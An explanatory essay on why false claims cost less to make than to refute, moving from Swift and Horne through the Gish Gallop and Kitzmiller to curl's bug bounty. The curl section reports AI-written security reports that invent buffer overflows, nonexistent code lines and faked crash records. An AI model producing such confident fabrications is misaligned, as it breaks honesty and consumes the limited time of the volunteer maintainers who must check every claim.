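# Why false claims are cheaper to make than to refute, and why they spread

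## The complaint that refuting takes more work than asserting

People who argue in public have complained for at least three centuries that falsehoods have an unfair advantage over the truth. The best-known modern version is Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, which says that refuting nonsense takes far more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted it on Twitter in January 2013. The complaint matters to anyone with limited time to sort true claims from false ones, whether in a newsroom, a court, a scientific journal or a software project. It usually concerns misinformation, which means false or misleading claims, whatever their intent.

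In disputes of this kind, a claimant makes and defends a claim, a refuter tries to show that it is false, and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a reader, an audience, a court or the overseer of an AI system. One person can fill two roles. For example, someone who checks a rumour for herself is both refuter and judge.

### From Swift to Brandolini

Jonathan Swift made an early version of the complaint in November 1710, in the Tory weekly *The Examiner*. In an essay on political lying, he wrote that "Falsehood flies, and Truth comes limping after it". His complaint was about timing, and the essay doesn't discuss how much work a correction takes. He argued that a lie people believe for only an hour may already have served its purpose, and he compared the late correction to a physician who finds the right medicine after the patient has died.

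The labour of answering came up a week later, when Swift was the one being answered. *The Observator*, a rival Whig paper, had filled two issues with remarks on one of his essays. Swift grumbled that the answer was about three times as long as the original, called this (with some sarcasm) a mighty advantage over him, and declined to reply. Each side took the other for the liar, and *The Observator* remarked that Swift's own paper had the short memory he thought essential to a political liar.

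The Anglican clergyman George Horne made this complaint in *Letters on Infidelity* (Clarendon Press, 1784), where he defended the Bible against sceptics who kept raising difficulties in the Old Testament. Settling such points could require painful research into ancient customs, a poorly known language and faulty translations. "Pertness and ignorance may ask a question in three lines", he wrote, and a learned answer will need thirty pages. He added that the next year somebody will triumphantly ask the same question again, as if it had never been answered. Since people generally like "short objections better than long answers", Horne expected his side to remain at a disadvantage.

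Horne was a partisan, and a sceptic of the time would have described the dispute differently. A three-line question that takes thirty pages to answer may be ignorant or good. A long answer shows that the matter is hard to settle, but not who is right, so complaining about the work of refuting a claim is no evidence that the claim is false.

In *Economic Sophisms*, his 1845 defence of free trade, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat wrote that his protectionist opponents "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth", while showing that it is only half the truth takes "long and arid dissertations". He attributed this to where the effects fall. A tariff does its good in one visible place, such as a factory that stays open, and spreads its harm thinly over everybody who pays a little more. In another of his examples, someone remarks that a machine has put thirty workmen out on the street.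 Anybody can understand that, and it may well be true. But to judge the machine, a reader has to follow a chain of effects to the final result, and Bastiat's opponents could dismiss anyone who tried this as a theorist. He did not accuse his opponents of lying, and he thought most people's mistrust of free trade was sincere. The imbalance can therefore arise between honest people, over statements that are true but incomplete.

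Brandolini got the idea when he watched a political talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio, just after reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of quick intuition and slow reasoning. He wrote in his post that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but Brandolini had not measured anything. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, describes the post as a "facetious tweet", and the website Bon Pote calls the law an aphorism. The newsletter Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers the weaker, more defensible claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Some critics go further and argue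 that bullshit is easier to refute than to produce.

### The cost ratio

The complaint becomes easier to examine once it has a number attached. The cost ratio of a claim is

cost ratio = effort needed to refute the claim ÷ effort needed to make it.

A ratio of 1 means that both sides work equally hard. Brandolini's law, taken literally, puts the ratio at 10.

Horne's figures give a first example, if the length of a text can stand for the work of writing it. The first edition of his book is about 16 centimetres tall, so 25 lines to a page is a reasonable assumption. Thirty pages then come to 750 lines, and 750 ÷ 3 gives a ratio of 250 between the work of refuting and the work of asserting. At 20 lines to a page, the ratio would be 200. Horne was using a figure of speech, and line counts leave out the research, which was the part he found painful.

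The second example measures work in time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Yates, a journalist who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, checked a popular YouTube video in which a pineapple importer made a string of medical claims. By Yates's account, the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to fact-check. Assuming eight-hour working days, the fact-check took 24 hours, or 96 times as long as making the video. The ratio would be 72 with six-hour days and 120 with ten-hour days. All three figures are well above Brandolini's 10.

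Neither number is strong evidence about the typical false claim. Journalists write about the video that took three days to refute, but not about rumours that collapsed after one phone call. Most false claims also persuade no one and never need refuting. People mainly refute the claims that caught on, and these may well be harder to refute than the rest.

In the Yates example, the time needed also depends on what counts as refuting. Yates had to check each claim and find experts to talk to, but he also spent part of the three days showing other people that the claims were false, which meant transcribing the interviews and writing an article they would want to read. Somebody who only wanted to know whether to trust the importer could have stopped much earlier. The 15 minutes also don't include any time the importer had spent collecting his claims.

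The number of false claims matters as much as the ratio of the time needed to refute a claim to the time needed to make it. If a claim takes one second to make and a minute to refute, the ratio is 60, but a refuter who meets it once will hardly notice. A refuter who faces a thousand claimants is in trouble even at a ratio of 1. It also matters whether a refutation can be reused. Bastiat wrote his book partly to give legislators a ready-made analysis of protectionist arguments, because he thought they lacked the time to work through each one afresh. Once a refutation exists, pointing a second reader to it takes very little effort, provided that reader is willing to look.

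### Lying, bullshit and the price of a claim

Brandolini's choice of the word "bullshit" matters because it has a technical meaning in philosophy. In *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) distinguished it from lying by the speaker's state of mind. A liar intends to deceive, and Frankfurt wrote that a person cannot lie without thinking he knows the truth. Bullshit requires no such conviction, and Frankfurt called its essence "indifference to how things really are" (quoted in Reitsma, 2025, *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*). The bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may be true.

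This indifference makes claims easy to produce. A careful speaker has to find out what is true before speaking, and even a liar needs some view of the truth in order to steer people away from it. The bullshitter skips that step, which leaves the work of finding out to anyone who wants to refute the claim. The refuter cannot simply assume that the claim is false, because bullshit is sometimes true by accident.

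At least one philosopher disagrees with Frankfurt, counting some evasive speakers as bullshitters even though they take great care to say only true things. That would mean indifference to truth is not essential to bullshit. The objection has limited bearing on how much effort bullshit takes, because a speaker who checks every statement no longer saves the effort of checking.

Honest people can also spread false claims with almost no effort. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* points out that someone who sincerely repeats an invented news story spreads bullshit without bullshitting, because somebody else produced it. A person who refutes such a claim will therefore often be talking to a believer who may care a great deal about the truth but has no idea how the claim arose.

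### Cost, reach and belief

Brandolini's law states only that false claims take less work to make than to refute, but people who quote it often mean more than that. They may also mean that false claims reach more people than their refutations do, or that people who have seen both still find the false claim more convincing. Swift was writing about reach, since his correction arrived after the audience had left. *Slopaganda* cites Brandolini's law in an argument about AI-made propaganda, whose scale and fine targeting have at least as much to do with reach as with the work of refuting it.

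None of these claims implies the others, as a few invented cases show.

Suppose a man makes up a rumour about the town's water and posts it where four people see it, none of whom believe it. The water company spends a week on laboratory tests and sends the results to every household, and the households accept them. Making up the rumour took far less work than refuting it, but the rumour reached fewer people and convinced none of them.

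However, a false claim can reach more people than its refutation even if it took more work to make. A broadcaster might spend weeks on an April Fool film that millions watch but hardly anyone believes. The next day, the broadcaster admits the joke in a single sentence, which most of the viewers never see.

People can keep believing a false claim even when refuting it took less work than making it and the refutation reached more people. A forger might spend months faking a painting's ownership papers to convince one collector. A laboratory could show in an afternoon that the ink is modern, and a newspaper could print the finding for a hundred thousand readers, but the collector might read the article and still trust the papers.

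Evidence for one of the three claims is therefore not evidence for another. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a paper on answering misinformation on social media, supports the claim about cost, arguing that fake news is cheap because its makers need none of the resources that reporting takes. On reach, *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation", cites estimates that people get a minuscule share of their information directly from fake-news sources. Cheap production has evidently not given those sites a large audience. The same paper warns against reading too much into such estimates, because counting links to unreliable websites misses falsehoods that reach people in other ways.

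A tool that let journalists check a video in ten minutes would narrow the gap between the work of refuting a claim and the work of making it, but as *Rescuing Counterspeech* observes, a correction has no effect on a believer who never sees it.

### Four proposed causes

Explanations of why refuters sometimes lose mostly involve four causes, and traces of all four already appear in Horne's short passage.

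Horne's three lines and thirty pages stand for effort. A claimant can state a conclusion and stop, while the refuter has to assemble evidence and explain it. It also takes much less work to suggest that something might be true than to demonstrate that it is not. How much less depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if nothing is shown. Horne's sceptics asked questions, so they had nothing to prove. If readers counted every unanswered question against Scripture, the whole burden was on Horne.

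Horne noticed that people prefer short objections, and a short claim is also easier to remember and to repeat accurately. Readers remember Bastiat's thirty workmen more easily than a chain of economic effects. A reader may find a refutation convincing but recall only the original claim a week later. Repetition probably makes this worse. *Slopaganda* cites studies in which people took familiarity as a sign of truth, but adds that repetition alone does not explain all of propaganda's power.

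Some claimants keep repeating a claim after it has been answered. Asking the same question the next year "as if nothing had ever been written" takes almost no effort, and a comparison of effort based on a single exchange leaves this repetition out. Those who persist may be sincere and simply find the answer unconvincing. But many claims serve a purpose other than truth, such as money or social standing, and a refutation does not remove that purpose. Some claimants also attack their critics personally until the critics decide that the argument is not worth the trouble.

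The last cause lies with the people judging the dispute. Horne hoped for readers with the "honesty and erudition, candor and patience" to study both sides, and clearly did not expect many of them. People who lack the time or knowledge to follow a thirty-page answer cannot tell whether it is sound or merely impressive. They have to rely on other signs, perhaps the speaker's confidence or credentials, which a claimant can often supply as well as a refuter can.

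In practice the four causes tend to occur together, but we can roughly separate them by imagining one removed. Suppose an assistant writes each of Horne's thirty-page answers for him overnight. If the sceptics still win over his readers, effort did not decide the dispute. If they still win when the answers are as short and quotable as the questions, memorability did not decide it either. The explanation then has to be that claimants keep coming back or that readers cannot tell which side has the better argument.

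## Duane Gish's debates with scientists: many claims against a clock

A scientist debating in front of an audience has to stop when the moderator says so, unlike George Horne, who could take thirty pages over an answer. From the 1970s on, the American creationist Duane Gish took advantage of this limit. Gish had a doctorate in biochemistry from Berkeley. In 1971 he became vice president of the Institute for Creation Research (ICR), which Henry Morris had founded the year before to argue against evolution and for a young Earth. Gish boasted of more than three hundred debates, according to *Duane T. Gish dies* (2013), an obituary from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution.

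The early debates often went badly for the scientists. In 1976 Gish and Morris debated two unprepared botanists from San Diego State University. Their colleague Bill Thwaites, in *Toe to Toe with Young-Earth Creationists*, called the result "a first order disaster for evolution". In October 1981 the protein chemist Russell Doolittle debated Gish at a Baptist college in Virginia and said afterwards, "I'm devastated". Christianity Today's *How am I going to face my wife?* (1981) reported that the preacher Jerry Falwell would spend up to half a million dollars to televise the debate. *Answers to the Standard Creationist Arguments* (1982) credits Doolittle with an excellent case for keeping creationism out of science classes, but also calls Gish's presentation "stunning".

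Gish moved quickly between subjects. He might start with gaps in the fossil record, go on to the second law of thermodynamics and the odds against life arising by chance, and then bring up Piltdown Man, a famous hoax. A Christian blogger who heard him in 1987 remembered "a quick-talking overload of facts" (GeoChristian, *Duane Gish of ICR dies at age 92*, 2013). No opponent was an expert in all these subjects. At Kutztown University in 1994, Gish challenged the astronomer Carlson Chambliss to explain how a butterfly could evolve, and Chambliss declined because it was not his field. Trott (*Debating the ICR's Duane Gish*, 1994) thought this was a mistake, because Gish seemed at home in every field and the audience would not accept specialisation as an excuse.

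The anthropologist Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), took many calls about such debates. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) named the technique the "Gish Gallop", which has come to mean making more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer. She objected mainly to the format, which let a creationist talk for 45 minutes or an hour while the scientist had to keep quiet.

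### The exploding beetle

One of Gish's favourite claims concerned the bombardier beetle, which sprays attackers with boiling-hot fluid. He said that the beetle stores hydrogen peroxide and hydroquinone, which would blow up without an inhibitor, and that it fires by adding an "anti-inhibitor". He argued that a half-evolved beetle would either explode or carry useless equipment, so the mechanism could not have evolved in steps. *The Bombardier Beetle Myth Exploded* (Weber, 1981) quotes a version from a 1980 debate that is about 150 words long, or roughly a minute of speech.

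A full answer begins with the chemistry, because the premise is false. In the spring of 1978, Thwaites and Frank Awbrey mixed the two chemicals in front of a class at San Diego State. They took elaborate precautions in case Gish was right, but the mixture only turned brown. The refuter then has to explain that the explosion is caused by a set of enzymes that the beetle keeps in a separate chamber. Gish had cited a German paper by the entomologist Hermann Schildknecht, so someone also had to read it in German.

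To explain how the beetle could have evolved, Weber said that insects already produce hydrogen peroxide and quinones for other reasons. Hydroquinone tastes bad to predators, so a beetle with a small sac for storing it would have some protection. Related beetles have such sacs but no explosive spray. A crude valve would help the beetle control when it released its poison, and the enzymes would be useful as soon as they appeared. This route is plausible rather than demonstrated, but that is enough to answer Gish's claim that no route was possible.

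Weber's rebuttal took five printed pages. Read aloud at the same speed, it would last around 13 minutes, about 13 times as long as Gish's claim, although part of it is about Gish's honesty. A debater could rebut the premise alone in 15 seconds by saying that the chemicals don't explode and that two biologists have tried it. But the audience has just heard Gish say that evolution cannot explain the beetle, and would still be waiting to hear how it evolved.

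Refuters make mistakes too. Weber wrote that Schildknecht said nothing about an inhibitor. A later article on the Talk.Origins Archive, a website of answers to creationist arguments, points out that Schildknecht did propose one, though to stop the mixture from degrading. The original error came from another creationist, Robert Kofahl, who admitted in *The Bombardier Beetle Shoots Back* (1981) that his translation of an earlier Schildknecht paper had been "cursory, rather sloppy". Gish eventually said that he had corrected his book, and Trott suspected that Gish had replaced the beetle with the butterfly in his talks. If so, the refutation worked, but switching to a new example took Gish very little effort.

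### Twenty claims in five minutes

Suppose a debater makes 20 claims of 15 seconds each, which fills 5 minutes. If every claim takes 2 minutes to answer, the opponent needs 40 minutes, so the cost ratio is 8. An opponent who also has 5 minutes can give two full answers and start a third. When both sides have the same speaking time and the refuter spends all of it on answers,

share of claims answered = 1 ÷ cost ratio,

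which here is one-eighth, or 2.5 claims out of 20. A longer debate does not help. With 10 minutes each, the claimant makes 40 claims and the refuter answers five, so the number left unanswered doubles from 17.5 to 35.

Two minutes is a short time to refute a claim. In Scott's example, a creationist says that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The refuter has to explain that Gould was writing about how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and then why citing a famous biologist would not settle the question anyway.

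The real formats made refutation easier in some ways. When the biologist Kenneth Saladin debated Gish at Auburn University in 1988, each man had a 45-minute opening, then rebuttals of 15 and 5 minutes (Saladin 1988, *Evolution vs. Creationism*). If Gish made one claim a minute in his opening, Saladin could answer 10 of the 45 in his rebuttals, at two minutes each. In his second rebuttal, Saladin told the audience he could deal with only "a small fraction" of what Gish had said. But Saladin had also spoken first, and in his assessment of the debate he called Gish "utterly predictable". An opponent who can predict Gish's claims can answer them in the opening, and a rehearsed answer may take 30 seconds instead of two minutes.

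The effect of unanswered claims depends on how the audience judges them. If listeners treat every unanswered claim as conceded, a debater who makes 20 claims finishes with 17 or 18 standing, however bad they are. Another weak claim is then always worth making, because it takes 15 seconds and the opponent must either use two minutes to answer it or let it stand. Scott described listeners doing something close to this. They accept that the scientist was right about fossils and radiometric dating, and then think "Yeah, but" what about the polonium halos? If they instead treated the answered claims as a sample of the rest, weak claims would hurt the debater, because three bad ones out of three would count against the other 17.

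American policy debate, a contest between school or college teams, uses the same convention. Judges generally treat a "dropped" argument, meaning one the other side never answers, as conceded. Many teams respond by talking so fast that an outsider can barely follow them, which debaters call spreading. Neither team gains a lasting advantage from this, because both can do it and both have prepared for the same topic. The judge takes detailed notes and may decide that a conceded argument makes no difference to the result. Gish's listeners weren't trained to judge debates, and his opponents often came prepared to give a lecture on Darwin.

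Scott suggested a different format. The creationist would have 10 minutes on one agreed topic, the scientist 5 minutes to reply, and the creationist 2 more, after which they would swap roles. Keeping to one topic helps the refuter because one answer can often address several claims, and the audience has fewer claims to keep in mind. The refuter still gets less time than the claimant, which looks worse than the split at Auburn. Scott wrote that the ICR had refused to debate whenever anyone offered it this format.

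### Similar claims in court

In 2005 similar arguments came before a federal judge in Pennsylvania, in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*. Parents had sued the Dover school board for referring biology students to a book on intelligent design, the view that some features of living things must have had a designer. The board's leading expert, the biochemist Michael Behe, argued that some biological systems are "irreducibly complex", meaning that they stop working if any part is missing. Gish had made much the same argument about the beetle.

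In 1996, Behe wrote that scientists had published "no answers" to the question of how the immune system originated. The transcript in the Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* records his cross-examination about that sentence. Eric Rothschild, a lawyer for the parents, went through eight journal articles that another witness had already discussed, then handed Behe 58 articles on how the immune system evolved, followed by a pile of books. Behe agreed he had not read the books. He called the eight articles "wonderful" but said they did not address his question, which was whether random mutation and natural selection could have produced the immune system. He wanted a mutation-by-mutation account that included population sizes.

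Rothschild's pile of papers somewhat resembled a Gish gallop, since nobody could read them all in the courtroom. But Behe could reply to each point, and did so at length. His replies showed how much evidence he would demand, and Judge John E. Jones III concluded that the case for intelligent design depended on placing an unreasonable burden of proof on evolution. Jones also rejected the idea that a gap in the evidence for evolution counts as evidence for design, so an unanswered question about evolution did much less to help the case for design.

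Refutation still took a lot of work in court, where the trial lasted six weeks and the written judgment ran to 139 pages. But the refuter could choose the subject and stay on it. The witness was under oath and had to respond, and his answers could be compared with his own book and earlier testimony. The judge heard both sides in full and had to give reasons for the decision. The right to ask questions probably mattered more than the oath, because Scott found that she could expose the faults in Gish's arguments on the radio, without an oath, by interrupting him.

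Jones hoped that his ruling would spare other courts the same work, though it binds nobody outside the Middle District of Pennsylvania. He ruled that intelligent design is not science and that the board's policy was unconstitutional, but he did not decide whether the arguments for design might be true. The trial is evidence of how a judge can reach a decision, but it offers little insight into what would have persuaded 800 people at Auburn.

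### Experiments on answering a science denier

In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments on the effects of answering a science denier in public. Five were about vaccination and one was about climate change. The 1,773 participants, in Germany and the United States, heard or read a radio discussion in which a denier made two arguments. In one discussion, a Mr Miller said that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that was not 100% safe.

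Schmid and Betsch then randomly assigned participants to get no reply, a reply on the content (the vaccine has a good safety record), a reply that named the technique (Mr Miller has an "impossible expectation", since no medical product is completely safe), or both replies. They measured participants' attitudes and intentions before and after.

Results were worst when the denier went unanswered. A reply of any kind kept intentions higher by 0.57 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.49, which are medium-sized effects. Answering the content worked about as well as naming the technique. The first improved intentions by 0.33 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.21, while the second improved both by 0.31. Doing both was not clearly better than doing one, and replies did not backfire, even among people who already distrusted vaccines.

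However, in five of the six experiments the discussion usually left the audience worse off, even with an advocate for science present. The measurements came straight after the discussion, so the effects may have faded. More importantly for Gish's opponents, the denier made two arguments and the advocate had time to answer both. The experiments did not test twenty claims under a time limit, and the gallop was not among the techniques the advocates named.

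Experiments two to six partly repeated the first with other samples and materials, which is reassuring, but the same two researchers ran them all. Their follow-up, *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), tested a different remedy, namely what journalists can do, such as giving each position as much weight as its evidence supports, so it is not an independent replication.

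### Whether scientists should take part

In the early 1980s, opponents of creationism were already divided over whether to debate creationists. Edwords (1982), in *Creation-Evolution Debates*, listed the arguments on both sides and favoured debating. Those against said that a debate makes the two positions look equal and suggests that the public can settle the matter in a couple of hours. They also said that a well-known scientist makes creationism more respectable just by taking part, whoever wins. Edwords replied that if no scientist comes, the creationist speaks unopposed and tells everyone that the scientists declined.

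Edwords also thought that prepared scientists were now winning. In Tampa in 1982, Gish told the audience that one of the biologist Kenneth Miller's slides on horned dinosaurs was wrong. Miller read out the passage from a leading textbook and handed it to Gish, and the audience roared with laughter. Miller planned to share a typescript and his slides with other debaters so that they would not have to start from nothing. The local school board had recently put its creationist curriculum on hold, and teachers told Miller that his earlier debate there had helped them. Edwords conceded that a court ruling in Arkansas had probably mattered more.

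Scott thought such successes were rare. The sponsors were usually religious groups that filled the hall with their own supporters, and she compared the visiting scientist to the team whose job is to lose to the Harlem Globetrotters. At Kutztown, Trott estimated that Chambliss had fewer than 50 students and colleagues in an audience of thousands. Scott also worried about the local science teacher who would face the audience's children afterwards. Thwaites and Awbrey, who had once mixed the beetle's chemicals for their students, also gave up debating and titled their 1993 article in *Creation/Evolution* "Our Last Debate: Our Very Last".

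The experiments support Edwords on one point, that an expert's absence is the worst outcome if the event goes ahead anyway. Schmid and Betsch added that refusing is better than taking part if it gets the event cancelled. They could not test whether an expert's presence attracts a larger audience or makes the denier look more credible, because every participant encountered the denier regardless. So a scientist would do well to ask whether the event will happen without them, who will be in the hall, and whether the format allows questions. If it is a Gish-style debate that depends on their acceptance, Scott's advice to refuse looks right.

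Scott's label has since spread well beyond creationism. Scientific American (2024) applied it to Donald Trump's performance against Joe Biden. A Patheos blogger doubts, in *The Gish Gallop Technique*, that it was fair even to Gish, partly because Scott was an atheist campaigner. A stronger objection is that a sound case may also contain many arguments, and an opponent who can't answer them can dismiss them all as a gallop. In a 2023 newspaper column, quoted by the NCSE, Scott defined galloping as pouring out information, "accurate or not", that an opponent has no time to refute. By that definition Miller may have galloped too. Edwords described Miller's opening at a 1982 debate in Tucson as thirty minutes of "rapid-fire attacks" on creationism, and meant it as praise. Miller and Gish differ in how well their claims survive checking, so anyone who accuses a debater of galloping should be able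 to show that at least a few of the claims are false.

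## False bug reports sent to the curl project: the cost of checking, measured

Scientists could decline to debate Gish, but the maintainers of a widely used program can't safely ignore a report that it has a security hole. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, found out how much work such reports can cause, and they kept unusually good records. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else.

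From April 2019 until January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, an offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine security flaw, or vulnerability. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. The person who sends a report is the claimant, and the maintainers are both refuter and judge.

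curl's security team puts other work aside when a report arrives, because attackers could use a real flaw against any of those devices. There is also an element of courtesy. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, told new colleagues for years that they could ignore ordinary feedback but not vulnerability reports. Researchers who report a flaw privately instead of publishing it are doing the project a favour, as Valsorda explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, so the project owes them something.

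### A buffer overflow that did not exist

On the morning of 28 December 2023, a stranger sent curl a report through HackerOne, a website that handles bug bounties. The report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, posted under the name hackers_ (2024), pointed to a line of curl's code that copied text with strcpy, a function that does not check whether the destination has enough room. Text that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, and attackers can sometimes use such a "buffer overflow" to run their own code. The stranger claimed that a specially crafted request would cause an overflow in curl, listed three steps for reproducing it, and suggested a supposedly safer function.

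The code did call strcpy, which programmers rightly distrust. To refute the claim, someone had to find out where the copied text came from and how long it could get. Users of the forum Hacker News later explained that curl makes the text itself, by encoding 16 random bytes as about 25 characters, and that the destination has room for 40. An attacker can't make the text longer.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes how he checked the report. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) The report was neat and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne, so he took it seriously. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, he had read the code three times without finding the claimed overflow, and he asked the reporter where it was. The replies contained more inventions, including lines of code that curl did not have. Stenberg asked several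 more questions and closed the report that afternoon. He could not be sure that an AI system had written the replies, but they showed several signs of it.

The refutation was public, but by November 2025 curl had received another false report of a buffer overflow in its WebSocket code. Both reports appear in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list of 36 such reports that Stenberg keeps under the name bagder.

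Older bad reports had been easy to spot, but a well-written one takes longer to dismiss. Stenberg summed this up as "Better crap is worse". Seth Larson, who sorts security reports for several open-source projects, raised the same problem in *Slop security reports for open source* (2024). ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes him as saying that these reports look potentially legitimate at first glance "and thus require time to refute".

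### Hours per genuine vulnerability

By January 2024 the bounty had brought in 415 reports. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, or roughly one in six, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. In his talk two years later, Stenberg put the rate of real vulnerabilities at one in 20 or 30 reports.

He had also estimated the labour. Each report occupies three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours each, wrote Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. If one report in *n* is genuine, then

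hours spent on false reports per genuine one = (*n* − 1) × hours per report.

At one in six, the team refutes five false reports for every real one. At one in 25, it refutes 24.

| Person-hours per report | One in 6 genuine | One in 25 genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (three people, half an hour each) | 7.5 hours | 36 hours |
| 3 (three people, one hour each) | 15 hours | 72 hours |
| 12 (four people, three hours each) | 60 hours | 288 hours |

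The bottom row is surely too high for an average, since the team dismisses most reports quickly. "False" is a little harsh, because some of these reports led to useful repairs. But the work per genuine vulnerability grows nearly fivefold in every row. The real increase was probably larger, because the later reports also took longer to recognize as false.

Nobody measured how long the reporters spent. If one of them needed ten minutes to question a chatbot and paste the answer, checking the report took between 9 and 72 times as long as making it. The ratio for Jeff Yates's pineapple importer was about 96, so curl's was not extraordinary. The reports were a problem because they kept coming, with eight in a single week in July 2025, and because the people checking them had little time. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and one report that was hard to refute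 could take up all three.

The problem got worse in January 2026, when seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and the year's total had already reached twenty reports. He told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". The bounty ended on 31 January.

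curl was hit harder than most. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly, and Stenberg could not fully explain the difference. On the other hand, a member of the audience at his talk said that their project had seen a 600% increase without ever having offered a bounty.

### Making careless reports expensive

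For minor flaws, the bounty could pay careless reporters much more per hour than careful ones. A reporter who spends ten minutes on each report, is right once in 25 times and collects the minimum reward of $500 can expect $20 per report, or $120 an hour. A careful researcher who spends three eight-hour days on a report and is right half the time can expect $250 per report at the same reward, or about $10 an hour.

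Ending the bounty removed the $250 as well as the $20. Stenberg knew he might lose some skilled professionals and thought the project might have to accept that. He also doubted that money was the only motive, because many people who sent false reports seemed to believe they were helping.

Several people suggested charging a deposit that honest reporters would get back. With the same odds, a deposit of about $21 would wipe out the careless reporter's expected profit, while the careful one could still expect about $240 per report. But it would deter only people who judged their chances realistically, and Stenberg thought many were dreaming of the $10,000. He turned the idea down mainly because international payments and refunds would make more work, and because some people with genuine findings could not or would not pay.

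Penalties helped less than he had hoped. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, and curl banned the worst offenders, but users could avoid both penalties by opening new accounts. When the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it.

Stenberg also mocked bad reports in public, which helped somewhat. One reporter told him this had ruined their professional life. He thought that was an exaggeration, since nobody knew who was behind the alias, but he conceded that the person might be a teenager who had made one mistake. Ridicule hurts most when the reporter has a reputation to protect, so it may deter a cautious beginner more than someone with a throwaway account.

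A more promising rule is to report only flaws one can reproduce. This makes the reporter do some of the checking, and a working demonstration lets the maintainers run a test instead of reasoning through the code. But the maintainers still have to run the test. In May 2025 curl received a report about HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, with attack code and a record of the crash. The function that supposedly crashed did not exist in curl, and the record was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

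It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty achieved, because the project moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time. In early February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". By the end of the month far fewer reports were arriving, but some people may not have found the new address. The project moved back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of payment.

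### Better reports, and many more of them

Reports were much better after the move back. In April Stenberg wrote that AI slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, close to the earlier rate of one in six, and more of the other reports described real bugs.

Signs of this had appeared earlier. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December 2025, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, and by his February talk such tools had helped him find more than a hundred bugs. Maintainers of over two dozen other projects told him in April that they saw the same change, which suggests that better tools contributed more to it than the loss of the bounty did. Some projects still receive false reports, however. ITPro reported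 that Google later paused its own open-source bounty because automated submissions were increasing and most were invalid.

Better reports meant more work for curl. By late May, the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At three person-hours each, seven reports a week take 21 hours, compared with six hours for the two a week that curl averaged in the first half of 2025. When a report is true, someone also has to fix the flaw, find out when it entered the code and write a public warning. Stenberg was already working 50 hours a week or more, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

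In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. One report reached him by private email and he ignored it. No emergency followed, though he admitted it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. On 15 September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, found with the company's new scanning service. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run code on a victim's machine. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities.

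Since 26 October the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, so reports of more serious flaws stay private. The team considered rejecting the least serious vulnerabilities, but the international system for cataloguing flaws allows appeals, and somebody else would then have listed them.

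On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner was therefore right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if ordinary bugs count too. By then the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 that the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

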